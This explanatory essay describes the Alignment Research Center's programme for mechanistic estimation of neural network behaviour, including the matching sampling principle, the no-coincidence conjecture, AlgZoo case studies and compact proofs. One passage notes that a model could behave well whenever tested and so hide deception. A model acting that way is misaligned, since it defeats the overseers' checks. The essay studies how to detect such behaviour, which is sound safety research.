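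A test that required accurate estimates of very small probabilities would exclude fixed sets of directions and antithetic pairs by their scores, without anyone having to define "mechanistic". If an event had a probability of one in a billion, a set of 66,048 directions would almost certainly miss it, and so would antithetic pairs. Importance sampling would still pass whenever someone could find examples of the event.

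Some methods fall between sampling and mechanistic estimation, and are harder to classify. 504aldo's estimator never samples the network it is given, but it uses numbers fitted to eight networks, on the assumption that new networks will resemble them. This part of the method isn't mechanistic under Winer's rule, which forbids that assumption for any object. If someone later derived the numbers from the mathematics of random networks, the same program with the same numbers would qualify. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that averaged two estimates, giving 75% of the weight to cumulant propagation and 25% to a batch of antithetic samples. It did better than either method alone, but a yes-or-no definition can't describe it as partly mechanistic.

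The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged such cases individually. Besides the prizes for the best scores, it offered $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leave the award to its discretion and say that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants. A clever sampler could still interest ARC if it rested on a new observation about structure. ARC said it would probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, but people would judge whether those entries advanced understanding.

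ARC has also tried to replace the informal word with a formal property. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, by enough to make its "cumulative squared error" finite. Roughly, this is the total of its squared errors over larger and larger budgets. For sampling, the total is

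V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit. To keep it finite, an estimator's error has to fall slightly faster than 1/N.

This property would exclude some of the tricks. Always answering "zero" gives an infinite total for any event that can happen, because the error never falls. Shrinking a sampled estimate towards zero also gives an infinite total, because with a large budget it is almost the same as ordinary sampling. If the conjecture had been true, ARC could have asked AI systems to search for estimators with the property, and perhaps found mechanistic ones that way.

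The main conjecture is very likely false. After ARC had worked on it for about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, which ARC checked in the proof language Lean. Hilton and colleagues are confident that the counterexample reveals a real obstacle rather than a flaw in the wording. They consider it only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to match sampling but not beat it. They see it as a larger setback for the hope of a simple formal substitute.

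Even if the conjecture had been true, the word "mechanistic" would still have been needed. Hilton and colleagues note that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often outperform sampling in this way without being mechanistic. ARC still sometimes asks AI systems to find estimators that outperform sampling in this way, but someone then has to judge whether those estimators are mechanistic.

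## Can a network be understood and still resist cheap prediction?

The sampling test would be unfair if someone could know everything about a computation and still be unable to predict it cheaply. A natural place to look for such a case is a process with simple steps and no apparent shortcut. One is Rule 30, a cellular automaton that the physicist Stephen Wolfram began studying in the 1980s. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and gives every cell in the next row the value

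left XOR (centre OR right),

where "centre" is the cell directly above, and "left" and "right" are that cell's neighbours. If the first row has a single 1, the middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and goes on without any obvious pattern. Wolfram uses the term "computationally irreducible" for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running them, and regards Rule 30 as a prime example.

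Rule 30 fits on one line, so by the compression criterion we understand it very well. We also pass the causal test, because the rule gives the result of changing any cell at any point. The rule is a faithful explanation because it is exactly what the automaton computes. We pass the sampling test as well.

Suppose the first row is random, and we want to know how often the middle cell is 1 after a million steps. Because of the XOR, flipping a cell's left neighbour always flips the value below, so flipping the cell a million places to the left in the first row always flips the middle cell a million steps later, whatever the other cells are. The possible first rows come in pairs with opposite outcomes, so the middle cell is 1 exactly half the time. A sampler would need about a trillion cell updates for each run, and after 10,000 runs its estimate would typically still be off by 0.005.

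If we choose the first row ourselves, there is no average to estimate. The sampler gets the exact answer from one run, but ARC's estimator can also do that run within its time limit, without generalising from examples. Irreducibility doesn't put the estimator at a disadvantage, because the sampler has no shortcut either.

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, and its designers meant it to be infeasible to reverse. If its first output bit behaves like a fair coin toss, the average of that bit over all 256-bit inputs is within about 10⁻³⁹ of 1/2, and a sampler would need around 10⁷⁷ runs to do as well as simply guessing 1/2. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 behaves this way, but a mechanistic estimator may presume it does until someone gives a reason to doubt it. The same goes for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a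 long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses.

A computation's average can be very predictable even when every detail is unpredictable. The average is harder to predict when it covers a limited number of patternless results, or when there is a pattern that nobody can find.

### Why ARC claims only to match sampling

ARC's circuit in which only 10 of the 100 input bits matter has 1,024 cases, whose results follow no pattern. An estimator that checks m of these cases and assumes the rest split evenly has an expected squared error of (1,024 − m)/(4 × 1,024²), compared with 1/(4m) for a sampler that runs the circuit m times.

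| Runs | Squared error of sampling | Squared error of checking and guessing | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.00024 | 65 times |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 | 4 times |
| 1,008 | 0.00025 | 0.000004 | 65 times |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 | unlimited |

The advantage is smallest halfway through. It is larger with few runs because the sampler is still less accurate than a blind guess of 1/2, and with many runs because the estimator has few cases left to guess. Half of the fourfold advantage at 512 runs comes from never checking the same case twice, which a careful sampler could also do.

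The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects many networks to have a range of budgets like this, in which the estimator has time to work through much, but not all, of the unstructured part. The estimator can easily lose a fourfold advantage. If it took five times as long as the sampler to check each case, its squared error with time for 2,048 ordinary runs would be 0.00015, against 0.00012 for sampling. ARC allows a fixed multiple of the computing time, which covers losses like this one.

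The only thing to understand about this circuit is which bits matter, because the rest is chance. A test that required an estimator to beat sampling by a wide margin at every budget would therefore fail someone who understood the circuit completely. ARC's weaker requirement avoids this error.

### Structure that nobody can find

The scrambling that ARC's Mike Winer sees as an obstacle to finding structure in finished weights is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. (This is weaker than hiding everything except what the program does, which is how Winer describes it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do that for every program.)

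Suppose an engineer has a program that turns each input into a random-looking bit. The engineer scrambles the program's code in two different ways and builds a network that outputs 1 whenever the two scrambled copies agree. They always agree, so the average output is 1, and a sampler will estimate this correctly after a handful of runs. A mechanistic estimator that treats the copies as unrelated will estimate 1/2, and it probably can't find anything in the scrambled code to correct the error. It also can't infer from a hundred agreements that the copies always agree.

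The engineer could correct the estimate with a short text containing the original program and the random numbers used to scramble each copy. Anyone with this text can rebuild both copies and see that they come from the same program. So the example doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that good advice exist. But someone who has only the finished network may have no practical way to find that advice.

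The engineer could have recorded this text while building the network, much as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record structure during training, but using such a record changes what the test measures. Understanding in ARC's sense then depends on what a person knows as well as on the network, since the engineer understands the network and a stranger with the same weights doesn't. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes that extreme examples of hidden mechanisms may interest only theorists. Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles networks this thoroughly.

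A network that puts its stored weights through a one-way function, such as a hash, causes a milder problem. Suppose someone tries random weights until the hash begins with 20 zeros, which takes about a million attempts. The stored weights show no pattern, so trying to explain the network by compressing them would fail. ARC suggests compressing the output of the one-way function instead, which anyone with the weights can compute. The problem therefore affects one way of writing the advice but not the principle itself.

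### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

Both obstacles depend on unproved assumptions about what computers can't do quickly, and two discoveries in late 2026 make these worth checking.

A one-way function can be computed in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the input's length) but can't be reversed in polynomial time on typical outputs. If such functions exist, then P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but can't be found efficiently. Obfuscation needs more assumptions. The construction that Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published in 2020 assumes that several problems are hard, including solving linear equations with errors added, predicting the output of a very simple pseudorandom generator, and a problem about elliptic curves.

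In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to MIT's *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2024), the hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes at least 2^(δn) steps for n variables, where δ is some constant above zero. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which remains open. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but would still need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a million variables. The refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions, which don't require exponential hardness. It also doesn't rule out the obfuscation construction, which requires its problems to take at least 2^(n^c) steps, where c can be as small as 0.01. It does rule out some of the most optimistic estimates of how hard a function could be to reverse.

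The effect of the second discovery is harder to judge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the newer American post-quantum standards were unaffected. Those standards rely on hash functions and on problems related to linear equations with errors, so good candidates for one-way functions remain. If the weaknesses extend to the elliptic curves in the 2020 construction, the case for obfuscation would be weaker, though obfuscation might still be possible by another route. A weaker case would be good news for ARC, because it would leave fewer ways to hide structure.

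### Outrageous coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its confidence that good advice exists on the no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, most mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, written by Eric Neyman for ARC in 2025, credits the principle to the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

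The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Below 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. This happens because the most natural way to count primes also gives some weight to their squares. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so if the two totals balance, more of the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3. People found this argument convincing without a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the assumptions behind the standard proof.

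The principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC turned a special case of it into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits. These are logic circuits in which every gate, and so the whole circuit, gives different outputs for different inputs. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

For a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle, this would be extraordinary. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect about a million such inputs, and the probability of having none is roughly

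e^(−2²⁰) ≈ 10^(−455,000).

Fewer than 10^70,000 circuits have the size ARC suggests for n = 20, so even a search through all of them shouldn't find one that has the property by chance. Yet some circuits do have it. The simplest flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones.

ARC conjectures that there is an algorithm V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice in polynomial time, and that meets two conditions:

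1. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept the circuit.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

V only has to establish that a circuit has some structure that could plausibly produce the property, not that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits no longer matter, so there are only 2ⁿ cases, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of spoiling the property. The probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Pointing out the untouched bits therefore makes the property plausible, when it would otherwise be a very unlikely coincidence. V should accept such circuits even though about 63% of them lack the property.

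The 99% also makes the conjecture believable. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. ARC, like most complexity theorists, thinks NP = coNP is false. (ARC's argument for the equivalence turns any logic circuit into a reversible one that has property P exactly when no input satisfies the original. Its footnote has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable".) *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* makes the difference between 99% and every circuit less reassuring by showing that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

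ARC's first attempt at a formal conjecture shows why the property has to be so specific. It required V to recognise circuits that output 1 on every input. V could have done this without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs, so the conjecture might have been true without anyone explaining the circuits' behaviour. In the current version, even when a circuit lacks the property, only about one in 2ⁿ of the inputs it would be natural to try violates it (about one in a million when n = 20), so sampling quickly becomes useless as n grows.

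The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, any circuit with the property also had very obvious structure, but this may not hold for larger circuits. ARC had also proved a similar statement about counting triangles in networks of points, but considered that setting too simple to be much evidence for the general case.

The conjecture seems hard to refute with an example. A critic would need an infinite family of circuits that have the property but lack short advice that V would accept. But if the critic proved that every circuit in the family had the property, V could accept that proof as advice. When a reader raised this, Neyman replied that someone could still refute the conjecture indirectly, by showing that every V must miss some circuit, even if no one can say which circuit. The conjecture would also lose its point if random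 reversible circuits had the property fairly often. Hilton considers this very unlikely, because cryptographers expect that no efficient test can distinguish deep random reversible circuits from random shuffles. That expectation doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. According to an ARC reply in the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

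One reader in the same discussion used Wolfram's irreducibility to argue against the general principle. The reader claimed that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them, and that mathematicians rarely notice because they choose to study the unusually neat ones. Hilton answered by comparing how unlikely a coincidence is with the number of places where it could have happened. Ten bits are enough to pick out any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will, and none of them needs an explanation. The principle covers only coincidences, such as property P, that are too unlikely to be explained by the number of possibilities.

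This deals with the automaton that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, which isn't surprising given how many automata there are. But it doesn't fully answer the worry about selection. The main evidence for the principle is that mathematicians have succeeded in explaining what they study, and they don't study a random sample of coincidences. They may favor neat ones, whereas AI developers don't choose networks for neatness, so the evidence may not carry over to networks.

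### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) found the no-coincidence principle dubious even within mathematics. His main counterexample was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size that is a multiple of four, there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed the conjecture, but ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to hope that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the explanation, which Matolcsi called an awkward foundation for an AI safety plan.

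Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data. The full reasons for that lie in American history, so anyone explaining GPT-2 has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if that is allowed, it's unclear what rules out accepting "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a brute fact too. An explanation that did so would miss the kind of deception that ARC wants to find.

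A related problem is deciding what deserves an explanation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might spend all its time working out Newton's theory, which the model never used, and not reach anything relevant to safety. Matolcsi knew of no way to steer the search towards the right facts. *David Matolcsi's Shortform* includes an imagined conversation in which an outsider asks what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and Matolcsi has no answer.

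In its first replies, ARC granted much of this. One researcher agreed that no realistic safety application could avoid the problem of brute facts, but thought it would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation. In a longer reply in 2026, ARC said it had changed its position. It now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and holds that brute facts enter only through data from an unknown source, such as the texts people write. On this view, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" in text would not need an explanation, but the rate at which a chess program wins after losing its queen would, because it follows from the rules and the two programs.

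To separate the two in real data, ARC wants to assume the simplest possible collection of facts and derive the model's behaviour from it. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC expects a preference for simplicity to exclude it. The plan is reasonable, but ARC has not yet tested it, and the reply describes it as something to try after explanations work in purely computational settings.

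ARC has a more definite answer to the worry about wasted effort. It no longer plans to search for an explanation of one chosen behaviour. Instead, the advice should describe all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator should use its computing time on whatever unstructured detail a particular question requires. In the circuit with 1,024 cases, the advice identifies the ten bits that matter and the estimator checks the cases, so nobody has to decide in advance which of the 1,024 results deserve an explanation.

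These changes make ARC's claims bolder and easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure in a purely computational setting by calling the behaviour a brute fact. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but did not resume the argument. The original post put the chance of the full plan succeeding at about zero and reported that people at ARC usually said 10–20%.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%. The goals rest on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model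 behaviors?* had already identified the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Christiano and Matolcsi therefore disagree less about whether the plan is unlikely to work than about what odds would make it worth pursuing.

### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

The checking method for the 1,024 cases beats sampling, and for a while ARC hoped that something similar was true in general. It expressed this as a conjecture about cumulative squared error, which is the squared error summed over all budgets. For the checking method, the sum is about V/2, where V is the variance of the output, and it would still be about V/2 with a million cases. For sampling, the sum is 7.5V after 1,024 runs and 14V after a million. To keep the sum finite, an estimator has to improve on sampling by a factor that grows roughly like the logarithm of the budget.

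Hilton and colleagues found mechanistic estimators that do this for several problems. One is the problem about random logical formulas described earlier. Another is combining random tensors, which are tables with any number of dimensions, into a single number by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A third is finding the covariance of the outputs of a chain of linear operations. The estimator for this third problem succeeds even in the worst case, whereas the first two results are for random instances.

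The counterexample that OpenAI's internal model found is a function with many layers of random tables. ARC published only a short technical summary of it, which another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote. In outline, the function works like this:

1. An input belongs to a group and has a starting state, which is a number from 1 to B.
2. At each of B layers, the group's table gives a new state for every old one. The entries in the tables are random.
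3. From each layer to the next, groups merge, B⁴ of them into one. The early layers therefore have an enormous number of tables, and the last layer has just one.
4. The output is +1 or −1, depending on which half of the range the final state is in.

An estimator with a small budget can read only the few tables in the last layers. With a larger budget, it can finish one layer and start on the layer before it, which has B⁴ times as many tables. Each layer is like a new and much larger version of the problem with 1,024 cases, and each adds to the cumulative error.

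By a rough count, if running the function took B look-ups, one for each layer, each layer would add about V/B to the total, and the B layers together would add about V, which the conjecture allows. But the function can be run faster. Two paths that reach the same state in the same table stay together from then on, so a program can trace some paths in advance, follow the input's path until it meets one of them, and jump ahead. The tables also use a code that lets the program read one entry from every layer with little more work than reading a single entry, so tracing the paths in advance takes little work. A run then takes about B^(4/5) look-ups, apart from rare failures in which the program stops and outputs 0.

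Faster runs let the sampler do more of them in the same computing time, but the estimator still has to read as many table entries as before. Each layer now adds about V/B^(4/5), so the B layers together add about B^(1/5) × V. This total is 4V for 1,024 layers and 16V for about a million, and it grows without limit as B increases.

By the same count, an estimator that reads the tables layer by layer still has a smaller error than sampling at every budget, but not by enough to keep the total within bounds. The matching sampling principle doesn't require a bounded total, so the counterexample doesn't refute it. But it is evidence against a stronger belief that Christiano attributed to ARC in August 2026, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem.

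The disproof covers only a version of the conjecture that counts look-ups in random tables. Hilton and colleagues think they may need a hardness assumption to extend it to ordinary computation, presumably so that a short program can generate tables that look random to any efficient estimator. One-way functions would make such programs possible. A complete disproof may therefore depend on the same kind of cryptography that can hide structure in a network.

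ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now call this a strategic mistake, and think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual questions, which are harder to hand to an AI system.

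## How the test fares on trained networks

Cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide random networks because it can leave out most high-order statistics. ARC expects this to fail on trained networks, because training can make some of those statistics large.

Suppose ten activations are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has arranged the weights so that their product is always +1. Any nine of them behave like independent coin tosses, so an estimator that tracks relations among at most nine activations will estimate the average of the product as 0, when it is 1. Tracking every tenth-order statistic is infeasible, since a layer of 256 neurons has about 4 × 10¹⁷ of them. But naming the ten neurons that matter takes only 80 bits, and ARC hopes that advice can supply this kind of information. The advice would probably need a small update at every training step.

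### AlgZoo

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026 as a set of test cases for attempts to understand a network completely. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but has not succeeded.

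ARC's case study covers three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A recurrent network reads one number x at a time and updates its hidden activations h, using the same weights at each step:

new h = ReLU(W₁h + W₂x).

After the last number, a third table of weights turns the hidden activations into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate the network's accuracy.

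| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version ARC built by hand | Does ARC's estimate match sampling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes, easily |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons | No estimate yet |

When the input is two numbers, a followed by b, the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built version, the two hidden neurons end up as ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). If the inputs are 3 and 1, the activations are (3, 0) after the first step and (0, 2) after the second. The second neuron is positive, which means the second number is smaller.

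The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly uneven weights. ARC proved that the difference between its two scores always has the form pa − qb, where p and q are positive. The network chooses the second number when this difference is positive. The values of p and q depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the point (a, b) lies in. In four of the regions, p and q differ in a direction that can't cause a mistake. The other two contain the line a = b, where a perfect network would need p and q to be equal, but in this network p and q differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

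So the network goes wrong only when (a, b) falls between the line a = b and the slightly tilted line pa = qb. The angle between these lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian, and the gap appears on both sides of the origin. Since every direction is equally likely for normal inputs, the error rate is the total angle divided by a full turn:

(2/4,096)/(2π) ≈ 1/13,000.

The calculated rate is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas tens of thousands of sampling runs would be needed to produce more than a few mistakes. Using the exact values of p and q would remove nearly all the remaining error.

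ARC also scored this explanation by surprise accounting, which counts bits for each fact an explanation relies on. Noting the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four hidden-to-hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, takes 14 bits. Noting which of p and q is larger in the four harmless regions takes 4 bits, and noting that they are nearly equal in the other two takes 22. Almost nothing is left unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. Nobody has measured how much optimisation went into selecting the network, but ARC thinks it plausibly equals this total, which would make ARC's understanding of the network complete.

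Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. It produced two estimates, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this counts as full understanding.

### The network with 432 parameters

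The largest network in the case study has 16 neurons that can each be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 10⁴⁸ patterns. ARC therefore looked for neurons with recognisable functions. The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far (or 0, if every number has been negative). At each step, neuron 2 equals the old maximum and neuron 4 equals any increase. On the sequence 3, 1, 5, their values are (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2).

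Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the maximum so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number changes nothing. ARC's hand-built network computes all ten of them, which takes 22 hidden neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it probably works differently, at least in part.

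This accounts for 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 are too densely connected to separate this way. The descriptions are also approximate, and the errors that ARC left out grow as the neurons become more complicated. Above all, ARC can't use this account to calculate how often the network is right.

Measuring the accuracy by sampling takes little compute. One run takes about 5,800 FLOPs, and 450 runs are enough to get within about one percentage point. A laptop can do the resulting 2.6 million FLOPs in a small fraction of a second. Yet ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

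A lucky guess could match sampling on one network. Someone who assumed that the 432-parameter network was always right would be off by 4.7 percentage points, which is as accurate as an estimate from about 20 runs. ARC therefore asks for an average over many networks, made by adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly. Retraining the network from different random starts is an alternative that takes more compute, and ARC provides five such versions.

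These networks would be difficult even without training because they are recurrent. Each layer of a wide random MLP has its own random weights, but a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, which lets correlations build up. In late 2025 the Alignment Research Center had no method that could match sampling even on random recurrent networks. It expected them to be much harder than random MLPs, partly because recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation. It also thought that solving them might be major progress towards the general principle.

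### Later attempts on AlgZoo

Keane, a reader of ARC's post, found that the 432-parameter network became 100% accurate when every input except the largest two was set to zero. With those inputs, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable once the larger numbers have been fed in. A network with a fixed pattern of active neurons is linear, so Keane could multiply the remaining steps into a single table for each pair of positions. The scores depended on only two or three combinations of the hidden activations.

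This explains far more of the mechanism than the five neurons do, but it describes the network on inputs where the network makes no mistakes. The real network is wrong 4.7% of the time because of the eight smaller numbers, which Keane's simplification removes, so an estimate of the accuracy would have to include them.

A commenter below *Returning to ARC* posted a summary, written by Anthropic's model Fable, with the much stronger claim that the commenter's software calculates the accuracy of the AlgZoo networks exactly from their weights. For the 432-parameter network it gives 0.953019, which matches a Monte Carlo figure to all six digits, with a stated discrepancy of zero. This agreement is a reason to doubt the claim, because two independent methods should differ by the sampling error, and reducing that error to one in a million would take about 45 billion runs. The software may have used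 the same sample of inputs in both calculations, which would make its answer another form of sampling. The code was private, so readers couldn't check.

The summary's description of the mistakes is more plausible. In that description, the network errs when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close for it to separate, much as in the ten-parameter case. By mid-November 2026, ARC's blog had not reported a solution to the challenge.

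### Proofs instead of estimates

A mechanistic estimate can be wrong, so a more cautious approach is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They tested 102 ways of constructing a proof on networks trained from 151 random starts.

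The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are nearly 17 million inputs. Knowing how the network works makes a shorter proof possible. These transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A proof can therefore check how much more the network attends to each number than to smaller ones, and whether it copies correctly, without listing every combination.

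A proof that doesn't examine some part of the network gives a looser guarantee, because it has to allow for that part doing as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. This is good evidence that proof length and tightness measure something interpretability researchers care about, at least in very small networks.

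Their main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by up to 0.01. A proof must allow for all of them pushing in the same direction, for a total of 1. An estimator based on the assumption that they are unrelated would give a total of around 0.1, because the effects would mostly cancel. The estimator's answer will usually be much closer to the truth, but it carries no guarantee, and it will be badly wrong if training has made the effects push in the same direction.

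*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later applied compact proofs to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, so attempting a proof exposed gaps in those explanations. But the problem has only 14,400 inputs, and a large network would require far more than a threefold speedup.

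### Building the explanation during training

In the main form of the matching sampling principle, good advice only has to exist. The Alignment Research Center's "train and explain" form also limits the cost of finding it. For every training algorithm T there must be an explaining algorithm E that meets these conditions:

1. E receives the same random seed s as T, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. T produces the weights, and E produces the advice.
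2. E takes at most a fixed multiple of the time that T takes.
3. A mechanistic estimator that receives the weights and the advice matches the squared error of sampling, on average over both seeds and contexts.

E can therefore follow the whole training run and add to the explanation as each piece of structure forms. This matters because the structure may be hidden in the finished weights, as it is in a scrambled program. Wu and colleagues' conjecture that mechanistic methods can match any estimation procedure also requires the estimator to have the training trajectory, or whatever other process selected the weights.

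If explaining a model takes as much computation as training it, the total computation doubles. ARC considers that well worth it to avoid catastrophe, but doesn't know whether E can always explain a model with no more computation than training takes. ARC's favoured kind of advice is a compressed description of the weights, and it is unclear whether an algorithm that has time to find weights with special structure also has time to find the matching compression.

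Winer of ARC says the advice should record every fact the model learns. If a model learned that a new refrigerant would damage the ozone layer, the estimator could then take the damage into account when estimating the probability of catastrophe, even if people didn't know about it. Winer calls the comparison with training a second, inherently honest model "very loosely correct".

In a discussion below *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher adds that a single explanation should be enough for typical questions, but a very specific question may need extra advice. If it takes n bits to pick out the question, answering it may require n extra bits of advice.

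### Advice that nobody can check

ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify this advice, because some useful advice has no short proof. In ARC's earlier example, a training algorithm keeps the most extreme of many random networks. If E reports that the network's weights gave the highest average output among a million random settings, and those averages follow a bell curve, the estimator can raise its estimate by nearly five standard deviations.

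This forced ARC to refine its view that advice should describe only structure. Advice should still leave out deviations that arose by accident, but it should include those that training selected for.

ARC argues that the lack of verification is acceptable because the principle guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. That guarantee holds only for an E that someone has shown to work with a particular architecture and training algorithm. It doesn't cover a faulty E, or an individual run that is much worse than average. In practice, then, researchers check the algorithm that produces the advice rather than each piece of advice. This is sensible if they can prove that the algorithm works, but much less reassuring if they have only tested it.

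### A network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network covers a very simple case, a network with one very wide hidden layer. Its first layer of weights is random and fixed, and only the second is trained. The estimator must match sampling for every possible second layer, on average over the random first layer.

Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here because the second layer can pick out whichever high-order statistics it likes. The Alignment Research Center instead approximates the sum entering the final neuron by a polynomial in the network's inputs, written in terms of Hermite polynomials. The coefficients of each degree form a table with that many dimensions. For 10 inputs, the table has 1,000 entries at degree 3 and a million at degree 6. (ARC had run out of Roman and Greek letters, so it named the tables after the Hebrew letter shin.)

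An estimator that has these tables can calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the polynomial by multiplying copies of the tables together and adding up the results. If the polynomial has only degree-2 terms, for example, with a symmetric table of coefficients A, then

variance = 2 tr(A²) and third cumulant = 8 tr(A³),

where tr means the sum of the entries on the diagonal. With terms of every degree, the sum has infinitely many parts. The cumulants then give the average output after the final nonlinear step.

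For the first half of the problem, ARC supplies the tables as advice. They fit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of sampling runs the estimator has to match, and ARC believes that an explaining algorithm can learn them during training. The second half is adding up the infinite sum quickly enough. Brute force works when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking in November 2025 for efficient ways to do the multiplications and to recognise which parts it could safely drop.

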